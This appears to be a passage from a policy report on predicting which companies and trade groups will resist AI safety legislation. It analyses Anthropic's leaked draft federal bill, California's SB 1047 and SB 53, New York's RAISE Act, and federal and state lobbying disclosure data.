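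The rule changed very little in this time, so something else must be the explanation. The cost of finding and fixing leaks had fallen, and some large companies had already fixed many of theirs. Investors also pressed much harder. In 2015, 37 investors with $100 billion in assets wrote to companies about methane. By August 2019, a similar statement had 140 signers with more than $5.5 trillion. Large companies worried that the worst polluters were damaging the reputation of natural gas for everyone. Executives at other companies suspected the large companies of "culling the herd," or wanting to drive out smaller competitors, but people at the companies that supported the rule denied this.

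Drahos concludes that an industry stays united against a rule when it is costly for most members and they think they can stop it. It is most likely to split when some members can comply cheaply and are under heavy pressure from investors, activists or the public. If a rule seems inevitable and the pressure continues, the industry may unite again, this time behind the rule, so that its lobbyists can influence the details.

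Some companies oppose rules they would be willing to accept, which Drahos calls strategic opposition. They need their association's help on other issues, and members who break ranks may lose influence or be left out of meetings. Others worry that a divided industry will lose more often. Companies also fear that accepting one rule will bring stricter ones, and the study counts this as a genuine reason for opposition. An executive called the first methane rule "the camel's nose under the tent."

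A company that publicly breaks with its trade association gives something up, so its statement is better evidence for a forecaster than a signature on the association's letter. Silence is also informative, and Drahos treats a silent member as sharing its association's position, whether or not it privately agrees.

Methane was an unusually easy case because companies can sell the gas they capture, and most of the argument was about whether to have a federal rule rather than how strict it should be. Drahos expects industries to stay united when a rule is expensive for all of them. If that holds for AI, transparency requirements and audits are likely to divide developers, and a cap on development speed is more likely to unite them, except perhaps for a developer that is already ahead.

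### The home state effect

Companies that already follow a state rule have less to lose from a similar federal one. In *The home state effect*, Meckling and Trachtman (2023) tested this on the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limits on carbon emissions from power plants. Electric utilities based in states with stronger climate policies were less likely to oppose the plan in court and more likely to support it.

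One reason companies take different sides is cost absorption. A utility that has already built wind farms to satisfy its state needs to spend less to comply with a federal rule. The other is cost avoidance, which can happen before the state has passed any rules. A utility depends on its state's regulators, so it may side with the state government in a national debate to stay on good terms. In Meckling and Trachtman's study of which utilities joined coalitions for or against national climate policy, state politics seemed to matter more than the costs utilities had already absorbed, though interviews suggested that both played a part.

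OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the home state effect cannot explain why they disagree with one another. It is more useful for predicting how their positions change over time, and their resistance to a federal transparency duty should fall now that SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws bind them. Cost avoidance is probably a weaker motive for AI companies than for utilities, because no state agency sets the price of a chatbot.

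A company may also support a federal law because it would replace stricter state laws. A developer that supports the law only because it has already absorbed the costs of complying should not mind if state laws stay in place. If its support depends on preemption, it wants relief from state laws.

### Predictions for AI companies

These arguments lead to different predictions for each part of the AI industry. The predictions are specific so that readers can test them against letters, lobbying records and votes, and reject any that are wrong.

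| Company or group | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supports transparency and audit bills by name, and hedges on government power to stop a model | It lobbies against an audit mandate, or supports letting an agency stop a model without going to court |
| OpenAI | Accepts transparency duties and audits in return for one national rule, and resists broad liability | It supports a strict liability rule, or backs a federal bill that leaves stricter state laws alone |
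| Google | Accepts transparency duties quietly and leaves most of the opposing to trade associations | It publicly breaks with an association over a safety bill |
| Meta | Resists duties that follow a model after release, for as long as it publishes model weights | It accepts those duties without an exemption for open models |
| Nvidia | Stays out of fights over transparency and audits, and opposes limits on computing power | It spends heavily against an audit mandate |
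| Start-ups | Rarely act in their own names and leave opposition to investors and associations | Many hire their own lobbyists against a bill that exempts them |
| Other open-weight developers | Oppose shutdown duties and liability for what users do with a model | They support these duties, or keep fighting after winning a full exemption |

OpenAI and Anthropic already test their models and publish some of the results, so transparency rules should cost them little, and OpenAI has backed audits. Google can spread the cost of compliance over a huge business, but it needs its trade associations on many other issues. Nvidia does not train most of the models these rules cover, so only limits on computing power give it much reason to fight.

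Start-ups fit the theory least well. Most frontier rules would not apply to them, so their adjustment cost is zero and the theory predicts they will stay out of the fight. But a start-up may expect the threshold to fall once the law exists, as the oil companies feared with methane. Its investors, who hold stakes in many companies, have more reason to act on that fear than any single start-up does.

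Ownership may matter as well. *Fighting the Future* (Finnegan and Meckling, 2026) compared similar American energy companies between 2012 and 2020, using their campaign contributions to measure opposition to climate policy. Publicly traded companies opposed it more than private ones, and companies with a few large owners opposed it less. They argue that a climate rule costs money now and pays off later, which is difficult for managers whose shareholders want quick profits. If the same is true of AI, a developer that goes public should become more resistant to costly safety rules. The finding gives no clear prediction for Meta, which is publicly traded but has Mark Zuckerberg controlling most of the votes. The study also covers only energy companies, and nobody has shown that AI safety rules bring developers a comparable long-term profit.

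### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft infuriated some of the company's usual allies. It is a good test case because hedgers and sincere supporters both write bills, so drafting one is not in itself a sign of hedging. For example, the House based its 2009 climate bill on a draft from a business group that included Alcoa and BP.

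Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order blocking a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Developers could pay the independent evaluators who checked their models, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws, including those on public disclosure and incident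 reporting.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how the order would hurt the developer and its users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder than now to get a court order against a frontier model, since it would stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

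The critics' interpretation closely matches hedging. Public concern had risen after a summer of AI incidents, stronger state laws were on the way, and a company under that pressure was offering Congress a milder rule. But Hashim also found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that escape containment. A company that only wanted to weaken regulation would have had little reason to add them.

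Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave the company's account in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published policy framework written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the risk thresholds came from California law, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to vote for any bill that did not limit regulation. He argued that the government's power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use it. Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws, and said it should be clearer that states could set standards for evaluators.

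Mowshowitz replied that people who circulate a bill are showing Congress what they are asking for. His point is the best argument for the hedging interpretation, because a company that wanted strong rules would normally start with a strong draft and compromise later. Anthropic's reply that Congress would not pass a stronger bill is plausible, but a hedging company would give the same explanation.

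On December 7, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document and had made the language on state laws too broad, according to EconoTimes. Amodei had not read the text and said that the company's position had not changed. But in October, a spokesperson had told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the company's framework. If Amodei's account is right, the draft reveals little about what the company's leaders want, but it is still evidence of what its lobbyists thought they should ask for.

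Hashim also raises another explanation. The executive branch had already targeted Anthropic, so the company may fear giving officials the power to stop its models. A company in that position could sincerely want strict evaluations for everyone and still want a judge to check the government's power over it. This would explain why the draft was stronger on security and weaker on blocking models. It would also mean that Anthropic was hedging on some provisions and sincerely supporting others.

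The revised draft will be the first real evidence of whether Anthropic is a sincere supporter or is hedging. If it is sincere, the draft should let states go further on evaluators, as Cimino said, and give Commerce a standard of proof that it could meet in an emergency. Only small changes to the wording would suggest hedging. Amodei has promised to lobby in person at the state and federal levels, which will make the company easier to check. Anthropic could also show its sincerity by supporting someone else's stronger bill, even one without the protections it asked for, or by not opposing an amendment that makes its own bill stricter. The strongest evidence would be if it kept asking for a law after public concern about AI faded and Congress lost interest, because a hedger would have no reason to do so.

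## Splitting a bill into provisions: California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Anthropic's draft bill was stronger on security than on the government's power to block a model, so the company may favor some parts of a bill and resist others. A forecaster can allow for this by asking who would fight each provision. Two California bills make a good test. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both, and most of the same companies and trade groups had a stake in each. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

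### The procedure

The forecaster first lists every duty, power and penalty in the bill, including the routine ones, then notes everyone who would pay for each, not just its main target. A rule for AI developers may also cost cloud companies or the state money. California's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to require eight new staff at about $2 million a year, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025).

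For each company that a provision would hurt, the forecaster estimates five burdens: staff and audit spending, product delays, legal exposure, lost secrecy and lost sales. The forecaster should also list who gains from the provision. The forecaster then marks each burden as certain if the company bears it every year whatever happens, or contingent if the company bears it only when something goes wrong.

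An example with mostly invented numbers shows why this last step matters. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on computing power to train a model that earns $200 million a month. A yearly audit is a certain cost of $3 million. SB 1047 set the maximum fine for a first violation at 10 percent of the computing cost, or $100 million here. If the chance of a fine is 1 in 500 a year, its expected cost is $200,000. A court order that took the model off the market for three months would cost $600 million. At a chance of 1 in 100, its expected cost is $6 million, twice that of the audit, but at 1 in 1,000 it is only $600,000, less than the audit. Nobody knows the true chance, so executives and legislators can honestly disagree about how harsh a provision is. A forecaster should enter contingent costs as a range and use the high end to predict who will resist.

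Size thresholds ought to remove whole groups of opponents, since a company below the threshold has no duties. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions that someone else had fine-tuned (trained further) at a cost of more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models in June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, so the bill would not have applied to any model that existed then.

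Start-ups opposed SB 1047 even though it exempted them. Local News Matters (2024) reported that more than 130 founders signed a letter with Y Combinator, a start-up investor, warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech." Many start-ups build on models that large developers release for free, and they would have lost access to new ones if the bill had made those developers afraid to release them. After listing the direct costs, a forecaster therefore has to ask of each provision who would lose if the covered companies changed what they sell or give away.

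### What changed in the text

The table compares the final version of SB 1047, as summarized in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), with SB 53 as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it just before passage.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Who pays, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Developers, if a model seems dangerous |
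| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | None | Developers, always |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Developers, always |
| Customer checks | Cloud companies must assess whether large customers plan to train a covered model | None | Cloud companies, always |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation | Developers, after a violation |
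| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Much the same | Developers, always |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Developers, after an incident |
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | |
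| Changing the thresholds | A state agency, by regulation | The legislature, with yearly advice from the technology department | Developers, if the rules widen |

SB 53 removed nearly all of the large contingent costs. What remained was mostly paperwork that the biggest developers already did.

SB 53 had been stricter earlier in the year. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added audits by outside firms over the industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The audits would have started in 2030, but amendments in September removed them. The amendments also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. An earlier draft had asked developers to disclose whether they could shut a model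 down, but had not required them to have that ability.

The audit requirement shows how resistance can move from one provision to another. The California Chamber of Commerce's two-page *Floor Alert* (2024) urged legislators to reject SB 1047 and attacked its provisions on liability, shutdown and customer checks, but did not mention audits. A year later, SB 53 had none of those three provisions, and audits were the most expensive one left. The committee wrote that Wiener had dropped the audits, along with much else, to address opponents' concerns. When drafters delete the provision that opponents dislike most, a forecaster should expect opponents to turn to the one they dislike next most.

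The bills also offered some groups a benefit. Both proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which the Chamber of Progress praised even while opposing SB 1047. The University of California, a possible host for the cluster, registered its support for SB 53. SB 53's final text also helped developers by barring cities and counties from writing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. None of the large accounting firms registered in favor of either bill, though theory might suggest that they would, since they stood to gain from audits.

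### The arguments against SB 1047

Opponents objected most strongly to liability for what other people do with a model. The California Chamber of Commerce compared it to holding an engine designer responsible for any dangerous car later built around the engine. The Chamber argued that no developer could safely release a large open model on those terms. Supporters replied that the amended bill was much narrower. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, developers had to take reasonable care, not guarantee safety, and the state could fine them only if their carelessness caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model and passed a computing threshold took over responsibility for it.

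However, the opponents had a point about fine-tuning, which the committee that backed the bill partly conceded. SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for versions that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model subject to the bill. The committee doubted that any developer could ensure safety over that range. It noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behavior after 50 to 100 training examples, or around 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The committee's remedy was to let a new state agency change the threshold starting in 2027, which didn't help developers deciding whether to release a model before then.

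The chamber also attacked the shutdown requirement, which open-source developers feared would force them to build a "kill switch" into models that other people had already downloaded. In June the committee limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled. The chamber still listed the kill switch among its objections in August, so an amendment that addresses an objection may not stop opponents from repeating it. The chamber also complained in August that customer checks would drive business away from American cloud companies.

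Opponents also complained that the bill was circular. An early version let a developer avoid most duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The chamber pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee agreed and deleted the exemption, which removed the contradiction but made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model now had the full set of duties.

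Some objections were about who should regulate AI. The chamber wanted a national approach and quoted Representative Nancy Pelosi, who called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed." Wiener said he would support a federal law but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology (Ghaffary, 2024). Other critics said the risks were speculative. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for one of the bill's co-sponsors, told KQED that people did not need to believe in a robot uprising to worry about hackers using AI to take down critical infrastructure.

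The Chamber of Progress argued nearly the opposite of the claim that the bill would crush the industry. It said the bill favored the largest existing models and would entrench the companies that owned them. Wiener responded to worries about start-ups by saying that the vast majority would have no new duties. That was true of the text but did not address the fear of losing access to open models.

A few critics thought the bill had become too weak. Writers in Tech Policy Press feared that passing the diluted version would let legislators believe they had dealt with AI and ignore it in later sessions.

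Newsom's veto message gave a different reason from most of these. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 is open to the same criticism, because it kept the computing threshold and added a revenue test that excludes still more companies. The trade groups pointed this out in 2025, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. If size thresholds had been Newsom's main concern, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. He may have accepted it because a law that mostly requires disclosure does less harm if it covers the wrong companies. Still, forecasters should be wary of predicting a governor's next decision from the reasons given for the last one.

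### Who moved

In June 2024 the Assembly committee listed 21 organizations against SB 1047, including two that would have accepted it with changes. In September 2025 it listed nine opponents of SB 53, four of which would have accepted the bill with changes. All nine had also opposed SB 1047. The number of supporters grew from 39 to 54, counting three entries for Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, as one.

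The 12 groups that dropped out include associations for fuel retailers, land title companies and suppliers of road barricades, along with the National Federation of Independent Business and the Civil Justice Association of California, which works to limit lawsuits. Few of them would ever train a large model. They probably joined a chamber-led coalition because SB 1047 could set a precedent for suing companies over what their customers do, and SB 53 set no such precedent.

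| Group | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then stopped short of full support | Registered in support |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | Sent legislators letters of concern | Absent from the official lists |
| Technology trade associations | Opposed | Most of the same groups still opposed, but CCIA and TechNet would accept it with changes |
| General business groups | Opposed, many with no direct stake in AI | Mostly gone; the California Chamber of Commerce would accept it with changes |
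| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator hired lobbyists; two small venture firms in support | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator absent from the official lists |
| Start-ups | Over 130 founders against; Elicit and Depict.ai among those in favor | Elicit and Depict.ai again in favor |
| Academics | Split | The University of California in support; a leading critic co-led the report behind the bill |
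| Unions | The state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) in support | SEIU again, joined by the state labor federation |
| Members of Congress | Several California Democrats against | Not covered by the official lists |

OpenAI, Google and Meta are missing from the official lists for SB 53, but they were also missing from the June 2024 list for SB 1047, a bill they fought. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* describes letters from all three. Their absence in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that they had stopped objecting.

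The counts also depend on when they were taken. A Senate analysis in spring 2024 listed nine opponents of SB 1047, fewer than half the number recorded in June. Two official lists for SB 53 were compiled two days apart, but the Assembly's includes Anthropic and Chamber of Progress and the Senate's includes neither. The Assembly committee also warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the latest amendments. Outdated positions could explain why the Business Software Alliance appears to have moved from conditional opposition in 2024 to outright opposition in 2025, against the general trend.

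Academics split publicly over SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported it. Its critics included the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, according to Fortune (2024). Researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a letter against the bill, and the senior Democrat on the House science committee opposed it in a separate letter, according to CalChamber (2024), the chamber's news service.

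Legislators changed their behavior much less between the two bills than lobbyists did. The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 and approved the final version by 30 to 9. It first passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 and approved the final version by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Each bill gained eight opponents in the Senate, although SB 1047 faced far more organized opposition. The early votes did not predict the later ones well, and a forecaster could not have used either to tell which bill the governor would sign.

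### How much the text explains

Objections disappeared along with the provisions they concerned, which is the best evidence that the text changed the coalition. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet sent a joint letter on SB 53 that no longer mentioned kill switches or customer checks. Instead, they wanted a 60-day period to fix mistakes before any fine, called quarterly reports on internal models excessive, and asked why one industry needed its own whistleblower law. They still raised liability, but more mildly, asking that developers not be held responsible for models that others had substantially modified. If these groups had just grown friendlier to regulation, they would probably have softened their tone on every subject, rather than dropping exactly the points that no longer applied.

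Smaller changes to the text in August 2024 had not had this effect. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulatory division and the threat of perjury charges, and limited fines to cases of actual or imminent harm. Anthropic had pushed for several of these changes. But Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator still disliked the bill, and so did Anthropic, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. The bill still had the release ban, the shutdown duty and the customer checks. Trimming a provision seems to reduce opposition less than removing it, at least when the opponents think they can get a veto. Andreessen Horowitz evidently thought a veto was possible, since it hired a lobbying firm led by a friend of Newsom's.

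The two bills differ in other ways, though, and three other explanations deserve a look.

The first is an expert report, published in June 2025 by a working group that Newsom, after the veto, had asked to study frontier models. The group's three leaders included Fei-Fei Li. Wiener presented SB 53 as carrying out the report's recommendations, and Anthropic cited the report in its letter of support. The report surely made the bill easier for Newsom to sign, but it explains the opponents' retreat less well, because they quoted it against the bill, including its warning about thresholds based on developer size. The report also endorsed independent evaluation, but legislators still cut the audits.

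The second is the fight in Congress over a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. While the ban was pending, companies had reason to focus on Washington, which could have reduced resistance in Sacramento. The Senate rejected the ban by early July 2025. If the pending ban had been holding resistance down, the fight over SB 53 should have grown afterwards. It did to some extent, when the committee added audits later that month. But the change in the bill's text explains that timing just as well, since audits were the most expensive requirement anyone had put into the bill.

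Companies may also have learned to live with such rules, but that cannot explain much if they were already doing what the rules required. Anthropic wrote that its support for SB 53 followed "careful consideration of the lessons learned" from SB 1047, which it criticized for "prescriptive technical mandates," and that SB 53 would make official what it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did. But practice had not changed that much in a year. In August 2024 Senator Wiener's office had defended SB 1047 on the grounds that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made." Learning about politics might explain more. After defeating one bill and watching its author return with another, trade groups may have decided that a mild law was the best they could get. Their letter on SB 53 thanked Wiener for his amendments before asking for more, which reads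 like hedging.

The difference in text therefore best explains why the general business groups left the opposition, since they had no other reason to, and the report best explains why Newsom signed. Both probably influenced Anthropic's move. Two bills are too few for a forecaster to quantify any of this. A fair rule for the next bill is that deleting a large contingent cost will shrink the coalition against it, with mostly peripheral members leaving, while the technology associations stay opposed and ask for more changes.

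### A second check in New York

New York's RAISE Act is a rough test of that rule. Its duties resembled those in SB 53, but the version the legislature passed also included a release ban and heavy fines, which California's experience suggested would draw opposition. It protected both contractors and employees who reported problems, with fines of $10,000 per violation.

| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, after the governor's changes | SB 53 |
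|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Governor Hochul's rewrite removed or softened both of the provisions likely to draw opposition and kept the 72-hour deadline. This is roughly what the procedure would have predicted, since a short deadline requires little of a developer unless something goes wrong, and even then it mostly takes staff time.

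The coalitions were also similar. The Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and labor groups, Hinton and Andreessen Horowitz took the same sides on the RAISE Act as they had on SB 1047. In both states, opponents were still asking for a veto while the bill contained the release ban and heavy penalties.

New York's legislature passed its bill five days before California's experts published their final report, so the report cannot have shaped the original text. But Hochul signed almost three months after Newsom and had California's finished law to copy, so the two laws may be similar more because copying was convenient than because of what opponents will tolerate. The procedure estimates opposition to a bill's text, so it also missed the spending to defeat Alex Bores in New York, which continued long after the governor had removed the wording that companies minded most.

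## Finding positions in lobbying records and public comments

California's committee lists made it possible to compare the coalitions against SB 1047 and SB 53. Congress publishes no such lists, so a forecaster looking for a company's position on a federal bill usually starts with its lobbying reports. These show which bills the company lobbied on, but rarely whether it supported or opposed them. Other records do include positions, though most cover only state legislatures or stop before the current AI bills.

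### What federal lobbying reports contain

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to register with Congress and file a report every quarter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who contacts officials more than once for a paying client or employer and, over three months, spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter.

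A company's quarterly report gives its total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, the names of its lobbyists, the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted, and the subjects and bills they discussed. The company doesn't have to state which side it took. Most state laws don't require this either, according to *CHORUS* (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a dataset of positions on state bills.

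The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, checks a sample of the reports every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) examined 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document the dollar amounts in 94 percent of them. About 22 percent of reports may have left out a lobbyist's past government job. The reported amounts are therefore mostly reliable, but the audit can't show how much lobbying goes unreported, because the law doesn't ask auditors to look for people who should have registered and didn't.

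The reports also arrive late. Companies had until April 21, 2025 to report on the first three months of that year, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*. On the same schedule, anything Anthropic has done since October 1, 2026 to promote its draft safety bill will not appear until January 2027. A bill could go from introduction to a floor vote before the public learns who lobbied on it.

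### What AI companies spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO found that the three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Their lobbying spending is still small compared with that of the largest technology companies. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

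Counts of the same lobbying spending can differ. POGO found that the three companies' spending rose 23 percent from the second quarter to the third, which implies about $6.1 million in the second. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, put OpenAI and Anthropic at $3.17 million together in that quarter. Anthropic spent $1.97 million, more than Nvidia, so the three cannot have spent more than about $5.1 million. POGO may have added reports from the outside lobbying firms that the companies hired, which would count the same money twice because a company's own total already includes its payments to those firms.

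Companies can choose which definition of lobbying to use when they report their spending. Nvidia (2026) used the tax code's definition to report $1.29 million for the first quarter, while Anthropic (2026) used the lobbying law's definition to report $1.56 million. Comparing one company's spending over time is safer than comparing two companies, as long as the company keeps using the same definition.

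Estimates for AI lobbying as a whole are even rougher. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) put lobbyists' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* searched lobbying reports for mentions of AI and found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, had lobbied on it in 2025. That was 168 percent more than three years earlier. Some of the growth probably comes from lobbyists relabeling their existing work. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who already lobbied on technology policy had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

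### Records that state a side

Eight of the 17 states in the CHORUS dataset require lobbyists to report a position on each bill, or at least publish the positions lobbyists report. They include Colorado, which passed the discrimination law that xAI is challenging, and Massachusetts. For the other states, Hall and colleagues used committee minutes and witness lists, which record who testified for or against a bill. The dataset contains about 13 million positions from 1997 to 2022. For the lobbying records, the team kept correcting its software until a random sample of 100 bills or documents from each state had no errors. For most of the testimony, which was much messier, it stopped at 95 percent accuracy.

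The 13 million figure overstates how much the dataset covers organizations. Arizona and Illinois supplied about two-thirds of the positions, all of them from testimony, and in most states the most common witnesses are individuals speaking for themselves. One Illinois bill drew nearly 90,000 positions. A forecaster should remove individuals before counting positions, because a petition drive can add thousands of entries without adding any organizations.

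In Colorado, organizations took a neutral position in 57.5 percent of lobbying entries but only 7.3 percent of testimony. Some neutral lobbyists only want information or a change in the wording. Hall and colleagues suggest that others may want to hide their position. Opposition outnumbered support by about two to one in lobbying and three to one in testimony. Witness lists are therefore better for finding committed opponents, while lobbying records are better for finding interested organizations that haven't yet committed to a position.

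Hall and colleagues also used the positions to sort organizations and bills into groups, so that organizations in the same group tend to take the same side on the same bills. The groups of organizations often matched industries. The method estimates the chance that an organization will support a bill, oppose it or take no position. The chance of no position matters because most organizations ignore most bills. The method can't sort a new bill until some organizations have taken positions on it, so until then the forecaster has to judge which older bills it resembles.

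CHORUS stops in 2022 and doesn't cover California or New York, so it cannot show who fought the recent state laws on frontier AI. It is more useful for learning how a trade association usually behaves. Researchers at Brown University run a free search site for the data, which the Institute at Brown for Environment and Society describes in *New website allows users to track lobbying influence across 17 states*. For Illinois's SB 315, a forecaster would need to check the legislature's witness lists.

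The nonprofit MapLight collected organizations' public positions on bills in Congress from sources such as press releases, company websites and government records. Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson (2020), in *Large-N Bill Positions Data from MapLight.org*, counted some 130,000 positions taken between 2005 and 2018, and warned that MapLight's research methods affected which bills and groups it covered. MapLight also recorded many groups that were not lobbying. Another team could match only 13 percent of its records to federal lobbying reports. A public statement in MapLight is good evidence of what a group thinks of a bill, but weaker evidence that the group will spend money on it.

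Comments on proposed rules are often the most detailed source, because a company that wants changes has to explain which ones. For example, companies commented on the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for compute reporting. Lobbying reports can help a forecaster find these comments. Anthropic's reports for the first two quarters of 2026 both cite BIS-2025-0001, the docket number of a Commerce Department rule on AI chip exports. A forecaster can look up the docket and see who filed comments.

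To turn comments into position data, the forecaster can make a table with a row for each organization and a column for each provision, then mark whether the organization supported the provision, opposed it or asked for a change. Form letters with identical text should count as one campaign. A second person should code a sample using the same written definitions. Without clear definitions, two people can reach very different results, as they did in the study of regulatory capture in news articles. The main limitation of comments is that they usually come after a legislature has given an agency its power. By then, organizations that would have fought the whole bill may be asking only for better terms.

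Like the federal reports, the California and EU lobbying registers generally don't show which side a company took. In California, companies report each quarter what they spent and which bills they lobbied on, and committee analyses list each bill's supporters and opponents. In the EU register, organizations estimate their yearly lobbying costs and name the EU laws that interest them, but don't give a position. European commissioners and senior officials also publish their meetings with lobbyists, which American lobbying reports don't list. The Commission publishes the feedback companies send on its proposals, and a forecaster has to read that to learn their positions.

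### Using a language model to infer positions

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, used federal lobbying reports filed between 2009 and 2022 to try to infer which side interest groups took on bills. They began with about 1.4 million pairs, each a bill and a line of text from a report that mentioned it, and kept the lines with words that suggest a position, such as "endorse," "defeat" or "watch." GPT-4 then read each line with the bill's title and labeled the position as support, oppose, amend or monitor, or set the line aside if it was too vague to tell.

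Two of the researchers labeled some of the lines by hand, and GPT-4 matched their labels on 97 percent of the 391 lines where they agreed. These were the easy cases, since the test left out every line where they disagreed. In a harder check, GPT-4's labels matched 91 percent of 1,182 positions that MapLight had also recorded.

For lobbying records that were vague about an organization's position, Kim and colleagues trained a second model on the connections between organizations, bills, lobbyists and legislators. If two organizations usually lobby alike and one has a known position on a bill, the other probably shares it. They kept a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 90 percent.

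| | From the text | From the network of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 25,099 | 54,204 |
| Oppose | 5,706 | 5,456 |
| Amend or monitor | 51,616 | 137,023 |
| All positions | 82,421 | 196,683 |
| Accuracy in tests | 97% | 79% |

The network model is worst at finding opponents, the group a forecaster of resistance most needs to identify. It scored 64 for opposition and 79 for support on a 100-point scale that combines the share of its predictions that were correct with the share of real cases it found. The 90 percent cutoff should have made the published predictions more accurate than the test results, but it probably also removed many real opponents. A missing "oppose" label is therefore poor evidence that an organization accepts a bill.

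The network model also cannot forecast in its current form, because one of its inputs is whether the bill eventually passed. A forecaster could retrain the model without this input, though its accuracy would probably fall.

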